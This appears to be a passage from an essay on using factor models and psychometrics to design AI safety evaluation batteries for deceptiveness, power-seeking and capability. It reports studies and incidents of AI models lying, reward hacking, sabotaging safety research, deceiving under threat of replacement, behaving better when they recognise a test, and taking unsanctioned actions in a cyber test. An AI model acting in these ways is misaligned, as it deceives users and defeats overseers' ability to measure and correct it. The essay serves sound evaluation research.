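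*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that a third explanation is also equivalent. Unrelated behaviours can become correlated because of how researchers select the models they study. Suppose half of all models lie and half, independently, seek power. Researchers include every model that does both or neither, because those models have a clear reputation, but only half of the models that do just one. In their sample, lying and power-seeking correlate at 0.33.

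Because of these equivalences, a network that fits the data is no better as proof than a factor that fits, as *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) points out. The tutorial offers a check based on partial correlations, which are correlations between two scores among models with equal scores on everything else. If a single common cause explains the scores and all the loadings are positive, no partial correlation should be negative. The partial correlation between the trading and coding evaluations used earlier, with sales held fixed, is 0.45, which fits both explanations. A clearly negative value would have counted against a common cause.

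The explanations predict different results when someone changes one behaviour. If a developer trained away one of the four behaviours in the network, each of the others would fall by about a quarter as much. If the correlations came from a common cause instead, training away one behaviour would leave the others unchanged unless it also changed that cause.

### Indexes built from their parts

A total score may also be just a summary. The Dow Jones Industrial Average summarises share prices but doesn't cause them to rise. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) uses this comparison to distinguish two kinds of model. In a reflective model, such as the factor model, a common cause produces the scores, while in a formative model the scores make up the index. The first principal component, which Petrova and Burden reported, as did OpenAI, is a formative index, so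 it doesn't explain why the scores correlate.

In a reflective model, evaluators can replace one good indicator with another and still measure the same thing, though perhaps more or less precisely. In a formative model, dropping an indicator changes what the index measures. Suppose AI model A lies in 10 per cent of scenarios and sabotages its task in 40 per cent, while AI model B lies in 30 per cent and sabotages in 10 per cent. On an index that averages the two rates, A scores 25 and B scores 20, but dropping the sabotage indicator reverses their order, with A scoring 10 and B scoring 30.

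An index has no unknown factor, so the three-indicator rule doesn't apply. Instead, evaluators need at least one indicator for each part of the concept, whether or not the parts correlate. An index of dangerous tendencies should include self-copying even if self-copying is unrelated to everything else in the battery. Evaluators also have to choose the weights, and the 2014 paper suggests judging an index mainly by how well it predicts outcomes that matter.

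Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (2011), describe a case between the two. A hospital stay can lower people's perception of their own health, and that perception affects how satisfied they are with their health. Because the causes don't completely determine perceived health, it remains an unobserved variable with its own error term.

Causes alone can't identify such a variable. Three causes and one effect give 10 equations for 11 unknowns, and the error in the variable can't be separated from the error in its only effect. Adding a second effect identifies the model, with 15 equations for 13 unknowns, but adding a fourth cause instead would not.

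Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining a change in the unobserved variable to decide whether its indicators are effects or causes. If all the indicators should change as a result, they are effects. If a change in one indicator should change the variable, that indicator is a cause. More deceptiveness should raise the rate of lying in the trading, coding and sales evaluations, so these rates are effects. Hacking skill is a cause of "danger to users", because better hacking skills would increase the danger without making a model lie more. Bollen and Bauldry say that no statistical test can definitively show whether an indicator is a cause or an effect.

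### Common causes outside the model

A common factor may reflect a difference between developers rather than a disposition in each model. Suppose developers differ in how much effort they put into safety training, and each uses separate training data for honesty, restraint with permissions and acceptance of shutdown. If effort correlates at 0.7 with each score and nothing else links the scores, they correlate with each other at 0.49, and a single factor, the developer's effort, fully explains those correlations. Each model could still have three unrelated habits, so that a change in one would not affect the others.

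Model size could be another outside cause of the correlations, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Kearns's work as a warning that simple factor models tend to track it. Evaluators can test for outside causes by comparing models of similar size that were trained in the same way. If the correlations disappear, an outside cause probably produced them. Evaluators can also add a behaviour that developers are unlikely to have trained for, since a general disposition should affect it but separate training for other behaviours should not.

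### Differences between models and structure within one

Even a real difference between models may not correspond to any single thing inside one of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes this argument about people. A factor model of intelligence explains why some people score higher than others, but not how any one person arrives at an answer. It therefore doesn't support the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

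They illustrate this by imagining Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Perception and memory are steps in this process, but "intelligence" is not. Deceptiveness may be similar. One model might falsely report that its program passed its checks because it planned to mislead the user, and another because training had rewarded reports of success. The two models could have the same value of the factor for different reasons.

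The factor structure within individuals can also differ from the structure between them. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, some individuals followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fit the differences between individuals very well.

In an invented example, evaluators measure how often three AI models state falsehoods and how often they leave out important facts, using three different sets of instructions.

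| | Instructions 1 | Instructions 2 | Instructions 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: falsehoods / omissions | 10% / 30% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Model B: falsehoods / omissions | 30% / 50% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% |
| Model C: falsehoods / omissions | 50% / 70% | 60% / 60% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 60% |

The average levels of falsehoods and omissions correlate perfectly across models, which suggests a single disposition to deceive. But within each model the correlation is −1, because instructions that lead to fewer falsehoods lead to more omissions. A developer who relied on the differences between models would wrongly expect instructions that reduce falsehoods to reduce omissions too.

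Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if it has the same structure within each individual as between individuals, and locally heterogeneous if its structure differs from one individual to another. A construct is locally irrelevant if each individual hardly varies on it over time, so that it explains differences between individuals but not changes within one. They consider it embarrassing that psychologists can't say which of these terms applies to intelligence or personality.

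People remember earlier tests, so finding the probability that a particular person gives a certain answer would mean repeating the question and, in the thought experiment, brainwashing the person each time. Evaluators can do almost the same with an AI model by starting a new session. But identical sessions differ only by chance, so to study the structure within a model, evaluators would need to vary something, such as its instructions or its stage of training.

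The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a factor causes anything, changing it must affect at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a person's value of a factor is only a position relative to other people. A value of 1 means that 84 per cent of the population is lower. It can fall to 0 because the person changes or because everyone else improves by one standard deviation. Likewise, an AI model could move from "more deceptive than most" to "average" without lying any less often, because developers released other models that are more deceptive.

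Borsboom does not recommend this purely comparative reading. He points out that studying the effect of antidepressants on depression, for example, hardly makes sense unless depression is something within a person. He claims only that the factor model doesn't require a common factor to be something within a person. Evaluators who want to attribute a disposition to one AI model therefore need evidence from that AI model.

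### Questionnaires and agents

The last premise is that whatever produced the scores will also operate in real use. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an action or choose what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to AI agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with information and turns its output into actions.

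Their main example is self-copying. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent actually facing replacement would see a workspace full of lunch plans, jokes about a rival company, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a model update. It would have to infer that the update meant its own replacement, and think of copying itself without being prompted.

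According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model answering a questionnaire differs from one acting as an agent in what it receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information. Evaluators who infer an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire assume that none of these differences matters much. They also assume that answers carry over from one real situation to another, which is a problem for most tests of any kind.

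Questionnaires also depend on models being able and willing to predict their own behaviour accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which paraphrasing the questions gave the same model nearly opposite personality profiles. In another study it cites, models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they worked through a questionnaire. More capable models showed more of this bias.

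Models also seem to know little about their own particular abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions. On factual questions, one factor accounted for most of the pattern in their replies, because the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. But after allowing for overall accuracy, the difference between two models' confidence on a question barely predicted which would do better on it. This study was about knowledge, not dispositions, but it shows that self-reports can share a strong factor without being informative about any one model.

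Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Questionnaires could give the wrong rates but still rank models correctly, if the models whose answers indicate that they would copy themselves are also the most likely to do it. Evaluators can check this by giving the same models both questionnaires and behavioural tests. If the factor behind the questionnaire answers correlated at only 0.3 with the factor behind agents' behaviour, even a perfectly reliable questionnaire score would account for only 9 per cent of the variance in the behavioural factor, and adding more questions could not raise this figure.

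### Changing a model instead of comparing models

*Position* (2025), a critique of giving human psychological tests to AI, says that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish that causal link, but researchers can test for it by altering an AI model's parameters, training data or context and checking whether the scores change as their theory predicts.

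If a common factor is a single disposition, training that changes only that factor should change each standardised score in proportion to its loading. For example, if training lowers deceptiveness by half a standard deviation, scores on the trading, coding and sales evaluations, which have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, should fall by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 standard deviations. Other training that changes only deceptiveness should change the scores in the same ratio. If the sales score fell by 0.60 and the trading score by 0.10, the training must have affected something besides deceptiveness.

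### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could change a model's behaviour broadly. After they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in many models and with other training data, such as bad medical advice.

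A common explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. That persona would be a common cause within the model. Other researchers point to the intentions that the training data imply, or to the training process itself.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested whether the effect is a single phenomenon. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on questions outside the subject of the training. They also trained controls on harmless data, usually with the same prompts.

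The shift in each behaviour is the increase in its rate divided by the largest increase possible. If a model's rate of a behaviour rises from 20 to 40 per cent, it could have risen by 80 points, so the shift is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 for the controls, so the harmful content contributed to the shift, not merely the extra training.

Most studies use a single rate of bad answers to a few questions. This rate tracked the average shift well but often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the two models typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times what chance in the choice of questions would produce. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and on false mathematics both had an average rate of zero on the usual eight questions, yet the code raised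 discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

This is evidence against a single disposition, which should produce roughly the same profile whenever the overall change is the same, but it doesn't rule out a strong shared component. Across all the fine-tuned models, one component accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variance in the shifts, and all eight behaviours loaded on it in the same direction. Deception dominated the second component and CBRN the third.

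The 77.5 per cent may overstate how much the behaviours have in common. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average, so most of the remaining variation is in how much the same training changed each model. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method barely affected Qwen because of its unusual architecture. If training has a stronger effect on some models, all eight behaviours will shift more in those models even if nothing else connects them.

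Grading errors could also make deception and CBRN look more separate than they are. The two AI judges agreed least with human labels on those behaviours, though the comparison used only about 22 answers for each.

The timing of changes can help distinguish a common cause from a network of behaviours that reinforce one another. In a network, the trained behaviour should change first and the others should follow. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training as they learned to cheat on programming tasks. This fits a common cause better than slow spread through a network, although a fast-acting network could produce the same pattern.

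### OpenAI's training experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to produce the opposite effect. In June 2026, they reported replacing 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that its developers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 of them and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense. However, the training rewarded many traits in many subjects, so it could have improved each behaviour separately.

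A second experiment addressed this by rewarding beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and declined significantly on one. Its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, and from 0.595 to 0.663 for avoiding deception in its written reasoning.

These results show that behaviours in very different tests share at least one cause that training can change. They are much stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because the training data were the only systematic difference between the two models. They don't establish what that cause is. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several alternatives in the experiment with all 15 traits.

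| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The conversations themselves, whatever the reward | Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations gave no significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations. Rewarding beneficial traits improved seven. |
| More refusals | Refusals on alignment evaluations rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. Counting only questions that neither model refused, 19 of 20 evaluations still improved. |
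| Better recognition of tests | On evaluations based on real user data, 14 of 16 improved, by an average of 3.6 points across the 16. |
| Greater capability | Scores rose by 7.1 points on a software engineering test and 4.7 on a science test. |

The reward clearly mattered, and refusals explain at most part of the result. It is harder to rule out that the model behaved better when it noticed a test. The average gain on the 16 evaluations that used real user data was well below the 9.1 points for all 53, as would be expected if it did. But those 16 may also differ in other ways, such as having less room for improvement.

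Jagadeesh and colleagues present the higher capability scores as good news, since the training did no damage. But greater capability is also a rival explanation to a disposition, because a more capable model may make fewer factual errors and have less need to cheat on difficult tasks. As before, adjusting for capability could remove a real effect, so a better control would be a model that gained the same amount of capability from ordinary training.

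Several separate habits could also produce a broad improvement. Rewards for good health advice might teach a model to check its claims, admit uncertainty and consider who could be harmed. Checking claims would help on tests of factual accuracy, and admitting failure would help on impossible coding tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues leave this possibility open, describing alignment as possibly one property, a few related ones, or a loose collection of behaviours that researchers happen to group together.

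Having 53 evaluations doesn't settle this either, because they all compare the same two models, and anything peculiar to one training run could affect many of them at once. Repeating the training would show whether the pattern is stable. Researchers could then reward one narrow behaviour at a time, such as admitting uncertainty, and record how much every evaluation changes. If the evaluations changed in nearly the same proportions whichever behaviour they rewarded, a single disposition would be the simplest explanation. If each reward improved a different group of evaluations, there would be several dispositions, and each would need its own indicators.

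## Designing a safety evaluation battery

Developers usually infer each disposition from two or three tests, or from many scenarios that all share one scoring method. A stronger battery would measure deceptiveness, power-seeking and capability by three different methods each. The nine scores would be enough to identify all three traits and to test the factor model. Finding enough AI models is harder, because models from the same developer behave so alike that 24 models may be only as informative as 10 unrelated ones. The battery could rank models roughly and track changes in one model, but it couldn't show that a model is safe to release.

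### What current batteries contain

AI developers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of whether the model deceives users, one about coding and one about a broken search tool, and three tests of whether it obeys restrictions. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a test called Blocker Deception but included only two tests of obeying restrictions.

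Two indicators can identify a disposition if each measures only that disposition and a related disposition has indicators too. OpenAI's tests might meet these conditions, but the Astra card's alignment chapter has no section on how the tests correlate. The chapter also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. These could serve as a separate method of measurement if the same teams tested many models in the same way.

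Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies heavily on an automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, one AI model investigates the model under test in 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. The audit produces a lot of evidence about behaviour, but all the scores depend on the same judge, so it counts as a single method for identifying a disposition.

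Petri is an open-source tool that works in a similar way. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri* describes a comparison that used 362 scenarios and averaged the scores of three judge models from different providers. In the earlier example, a single judge's bias lowered reliability from 0.87 to 0.60, and averaging three judges with unrelated biases would raise it to 0.76. But evaluators also need each judge's separate scores to estimate how much the judges' preferences affect the results.

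Bloom, another open-source tool, generates scenarios from a description of a behaviour. Petrova and Burden used it for part of their battery, which has about 24 scenarios per behaviour. Tools like this make adding scenarios easy, but scenarios all written by one AI model may share patterns particular to that model.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. It reports how often 20 models reward hack, or cheat to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers write and run the benchmarks, and they keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

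GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios. A model could get this average by cheating rarely in every scenario, or by cheating a fifth of the time in one and never in the other 24. Those patterns would suggest different dispositions. To tell whether the scenarios measure one tendency, evaluators would need to know how cheating rates in different scenarios correlate across models.

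### Defining the behaviour and its conditions

Designers of a battery should first specify which behaviour counts as an indicator and under what conditions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess using its "ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five attempts. The original test may have measured how the model interpreted an instruction, not whether it was willing to cheat.

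Pressure also affects how often a model deceives. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional settings. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether the model has an added reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived 3 per cent of the time without the inducement and almost 100 per cent with it, while Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 58 to 83 per cent. Grok was therefore more honest than Claude under neutral conditions but less honest under pressure.

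Evaluators could define deceptiveness as a tendency to give users false information that the model's own records contradict when the truth would disappoint them, and power-seeking as a tendency to take or keep access that the task doesn't require. Half of the scenarios for each disposition could include an inducement. Evaluators should report the results with and without the inducement separately, because an average would hide a reversal like Grok's.

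### Three methods and nine scores

The methods should differ in format, author and scorer. This is one possible design:

| | Logged tasks | Simulated conversations | Replayed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | An agent works with files and tools | A simulated user talks to the model | The model continues a real user's session |
| Author | The evaluators | An outside team with an AI auditor | Users |
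| Scorer | A program that reads the logs | A panel of AI judges | Human graders |
| Deceptiveness | Reports that a failed check passed | Hides a defect from a customer | Claims to have done work it skipped |
| Power-seeking | Takes permissions it doesn't need | Presses for authority over colleagues | Keeps access after finishing |
| Capability | Completes tasks | Answers technical questions correctly | Does work that experts rate highly |

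A program is useful for logged tasks because AI judges often miss misconduct in long records. A news report by 杨 (2026), *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test in which AI models had to find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. The median record was over a million characters long, and usually only one command in a record was used to cheat. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

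Evaluators can avoid having to search for cheating by planting opportunities to cheat and using a program to detect when a model takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of coding and command-line tasks. But the program can catch only the kinds of cheating its designers planned for.

Each disposition also needs at least one indicator that evaluators expect to reflect that disposition alone. In the logged tasks, a false report should gain the model only approval and require almost no skill. Taking extra permissions should take one command and no lie. In the ordinary tasks that measure capability, the model should have nothing to gain from lying or taking access.

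The evaluators should then write down the loadings they expect before they see any results. Otherwise they could rotate the factors until the results matched whatever they wanted to find. The following values are invented:

| Score | Deceptiveness | Power-seeking | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged: false reports | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Logged: extra permissions | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Logged: tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
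| Conversations: hidden defects | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Conversations: pressing for authority | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Conversations: correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Replayed: skipped work | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Replayed: kept access | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replayed: quality of work | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The loading of −0.3 reflects a guess that more capable models have less reason to skip work. If capability and deceptiveness are unrelated, false reports and skipped work should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The evaluators could decide in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would count against the idea that both measure deceptiveness.

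### Counting equations and unknowns

Nine scores give 45 variances and covariances. If each score had only one loading, there would be 30 unknowns:

- nine loadings
- nine unique variances
- three correlations between the dispositions
- nine covariances between errors, three for each method

This leaves 15 degrees of freedom for testing the model. The five extra loadings in the table reduce that to 10.

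If the evaluators overestimated how many scores are pure, the model would still be identified as long as each disposition had one pure score. The other six scores could each reflect all three dispositions, which would add 12 unknowns to the original 30 and leave three degrees of freedom. The three scores within each method must still reflect the dispositions in clearly different proportions.

Without the capability scores, the battery would have 21 equations for 16 unknowns. It would still be identified, but the evaluators couldn't tell whether capability affects the other scores.

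Dropping a method would do more damage. Without the replayed sessions, the battery would have only two methods, so the loadings would not be identified and the evaluators couldn't tell which score to trust.

They could still find out how the dispositions are related. Suppose that all four scores for deceptiveness and power-seeking are pure, with loadings of 0.6 except for 0.5 on pressing for authority, and that the dispositions correlate at 0.3. The two deceptiveness scores then correlate at 0.36 and the two power-seeking scores at 0.30. Across both methods and dispositions, the correlations are 0.09 and 0.108. The loadings cancel in the following calculation:

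√(0.09 × 0.108 / (0.36 × 0.30)) = 0.3

Two methods can therefore be enough to study how dispositions are related, but not to score a model.

Using one judge for all nine scores would be even worse, because the errors of any two scores could then be related. The 36 error covariances and nine unique variances would use up all 45 equations, leaving none to estimate the loadings.

If the evaluators ignored the correlation that the judge adds between scores, their model could fit well and still give wrong estimates. Suppose every loading is 0.6, every pair of dispositions correlates at 0.3, and the judge adds 0.3 to each correlation between scores. Scores for the same disposition would then correlate at 0.66, and scores for different dispositions at 0.408. A model that assumes independent errors would fit these correlations perfectly, but it would estimate the loadings at 0.81 and the correlations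 between dispositions at 0.62, more than twice their true value.

### How many AI models

The sample size for estimating loadings is the number of AI models, not the number of scenarios or runs. A correlation estimated from n unrelated models has a standard error (typical chance error) of about 1/√(n − 1) when the true correlation is near zero.

| AI models | Example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
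| 9 | Xu and colleagues | 0.35 |
| 13 | OpenAI's 33 alignment evaluations | 0.29 |
| 20 | Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark | 0.23 |
| 24 | Petrova and Burden | 0.21 |
| 134 | The eight-benchmark study | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues' benchmark tested nine models on three families of tasks, which were using tools, coding and long projects. Under neutral conditions, the models' published deception rates correlate at 0.026 for tools and coding, 0.33 for tools and long projects, and 0.67 for coding and long projects. The three-indicator formula gives a squared loading of 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.026 = 8.5 for long projects, but a squared loading cannot exceed 1. Nine models are too few to tell whether the three families don't share a disposition or chance distorted the correlations.

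Even 24 AI models would be too few for the nine-score battery. The statistical model has 35 unknowns, and a correlation of 0.30 would be less than two standard errors from zero. With 134 AI models, it would be more than three standard errors from zero. To reach 134, evaluators would need to include older models and models that anyone can download.

These standard errors are too small if the models are related. Each developer reuses data and training methods across its models, so they tend to behave alike. In Petrova and Burden's published overall scores, differences between developers account for about 80 per cent of the variance. If the same were true of each behaviour, 24 models from nine developers would give about as much information about a correlation as 10 unrelated models, and the correlation's standard error would be about 0.3.

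Sometimes two names refer to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Counting them as separate models in a factor analysis would add a row of data but hardly any information.

Evaluators can check how related models affect the results by repeating the analysis with one model from each developer. They can also compare models only with others from the same developer, to test for outside causes such as training effort. But removing all differences between developers could also remove real differences in disposition, just as regressing out capability can.

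### Models with a known disposition

Researchers can train models to be deceptive and check whether the battery detects the deception. Anthropic ran a similar test on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, and found that its pre-release audits could catch them.

A more informative version would train several copies of one model to different degrees of deceptiveness. Their false-report, hidden-defect and skipped-work scores should rise with deceptiveness, each in proportion to its loading. If the extra-permissions score rose too, it might be partly measuring deceptiveness. But the training might also have made the models more power-seeking, since narrow training on insecure code made models misbehave in many other ways. The researchers could repeat the experiment with different training data to see whether the same scores rise each time.

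Trained models also provide examples of rare dispositions. With 20 models trained to scheme, evaluators could estimate what fraction of schemers a test misses. The estimate would apply only to schemers like the trained ones, though, and a model that had learned to hide its goals might be much harder to catch than one that sabotages openly.

Evaluators should keep models deliberately trained to score high out of the main factor analysis. Suppose two scores are unrelated among 20 ordinary models, and the evaluators add five models trained to be three standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across all 25 would be about 0.59, which would produce a factor that doesn't exist among the ordinary models.

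Romero and colleagues recommend prompting a model to show each of their 28 propensities. This takes fewer resources than training the model to show them, but the model may only be playing a role.

### Comparing generations of models

To compare older and newer models, evaluators have to assume measurement invariance. This means that models with the same disposition have the same expected scores, whichever generation they belong to. With unstandardised scores, the one-factor equation has an extra term:

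x = τ + λF + e

τ is the expected score of a model with F = 0. If λ differs between generations, the score measures the disposition better in one generation than in the other. If τ differs, newer models can score lower without being less deceptive.

Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit, where it scored better than several earlier models. That conclusion is justified only if the audit works equally well on all of them. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation needs explicit standards for such comparisons, because AI systems can change in ways that observers can't see directly.

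Evaluation awareness is a likely reason for τ to change. In Anthropic's tests, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and points out that the system card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

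Differences in test awareness could substantially affect the comparison. Suppose both models would misbehave in 10 per cent of transcripts if they never suspected a test, and suppose awareness always prevents misbehaviour. Mythos 5.2 would then misbehave in 5.7 per cent of transcripts and Opus 5 in 6.8 per cent, so the rate for Mythos 5.2 would be 16 per cent lower even though the models had the same disposition. If awareness only halved the rate of misbehaviour, the difference would be about 7 per cent.

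OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would be right if awareness made the newer model behave better in tests, but the scores alone don't show whether it did.

If a new generation of models is less deceptive, its scores should improve on all three deceptiveness measures, roughly in proportion to their loadings. If it has only become better at recognising artificial tests, its scores should improve on logged tasks and simulated conversations but not on replayed sessions. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations if the models also recognise the replayed sessions.

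The battery may also change. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic to reduce evaluation awareness. Such updates are worthwhile, but evaluators then have to retest old models with the new version. If developers had withdrawn the old models, keeping some scenarios and one version of each judge unchanged would still link the old results to the new ones.

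A full test of invariance estimates the loadings separately for each generation, which would take far more models than most generations contain. Evaluators can more easily compare individual scenarios. If older and newer models have the same overall score but differ greatly on a few scenarios, those scenarios probably don't measure the disposition in the same way for both. This comparison would miss a change that affects every scenario equally.

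### Ranking, tracking and clearing models

The battery would rank models only roughly. With three scores that each load at 0.6 on deceptiveness and have unrelated errors, the best estimate shares 63 per cent of its variance with deceptiveness and would put about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Adding scores from two more methods would reduce this to about one in six. Evaluators should therefore report groups of similar models rather than exact ranks.

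Tracking one model is easier than ranking several because evaluators can give the same scenarios to each version. Any peculiar reaction to a scenario that both versions share cancels out, so repeated runs are much more useful for tracking than for ranking. Suppose a model's rate of false reports falls from 20 to 15 per cent over 300 scenarios. With one run of each, the standard error of the change is at most about 3 points, so the fall could be chance. With five runs of each, it would be about 1.4 points if the reactions stayed the same. The evaluators could then be confident that behaviour had changed in those scenarios, but they would still have to check that the new version hadn't just learned to recognise them.

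Clearing a model for release requires evidence about rare and serious failures, which average scores don't provide. Suppose a model commits no serious failure in the 600 episodes that test deceptiveness and power-seeking. By the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5 per cent, which would mean 5,000 failures in a million similar situations.

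An average can also hide a condition under which the model behaves dangerously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If this had been one of 900 equally weighted scenarios, its 21 per cent failure rate would have added only 0.02 percentage points to the average failure rate.

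After recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument for releasing models on behavioural scores, experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process, and safeguards that could limit the harm from a misaligned model.

Test results are more useful for blocking a release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes one such decision. A developer doesn't need a factor model to make it, because frequently deceiving users in realistic situations is a reason not to release a model, whether or not the behaviour reflects a general disposition.

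### What the battery would cost

With the variances assumed earlier for models, scenarios and runs, running 100 scenarios once each per score would give a reliability of 0.92 within each method and require 900 episodes per model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At those prices, an episode with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $2. Testing one model would therefore cost $1,800, and testing 134 would cost about $240,000, or less if most were cheaper to run.

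Human graders could cost more. If each of the 300 replayed sessions took 15 minutes to grade, at $40 an hour, grading would cost $3,000 per model, or about $400,000 for 134 models. Scoring the same 100 sessions for deceptiveness, power-seeking and capability could cut this by up to two-thirds. The errors in the three scores would then be related, but the statistical model already allows for related errors within a method.

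A developer that wants only to track its own model can skip the 134 models and spend the money on repeated runs. Establishing that a model is safe by testing alone would cost far more. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious failures occur less than once in a million episodes, a developer would need to run about three million episodes without one. At $2 an episode, that would cost $6 million, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.
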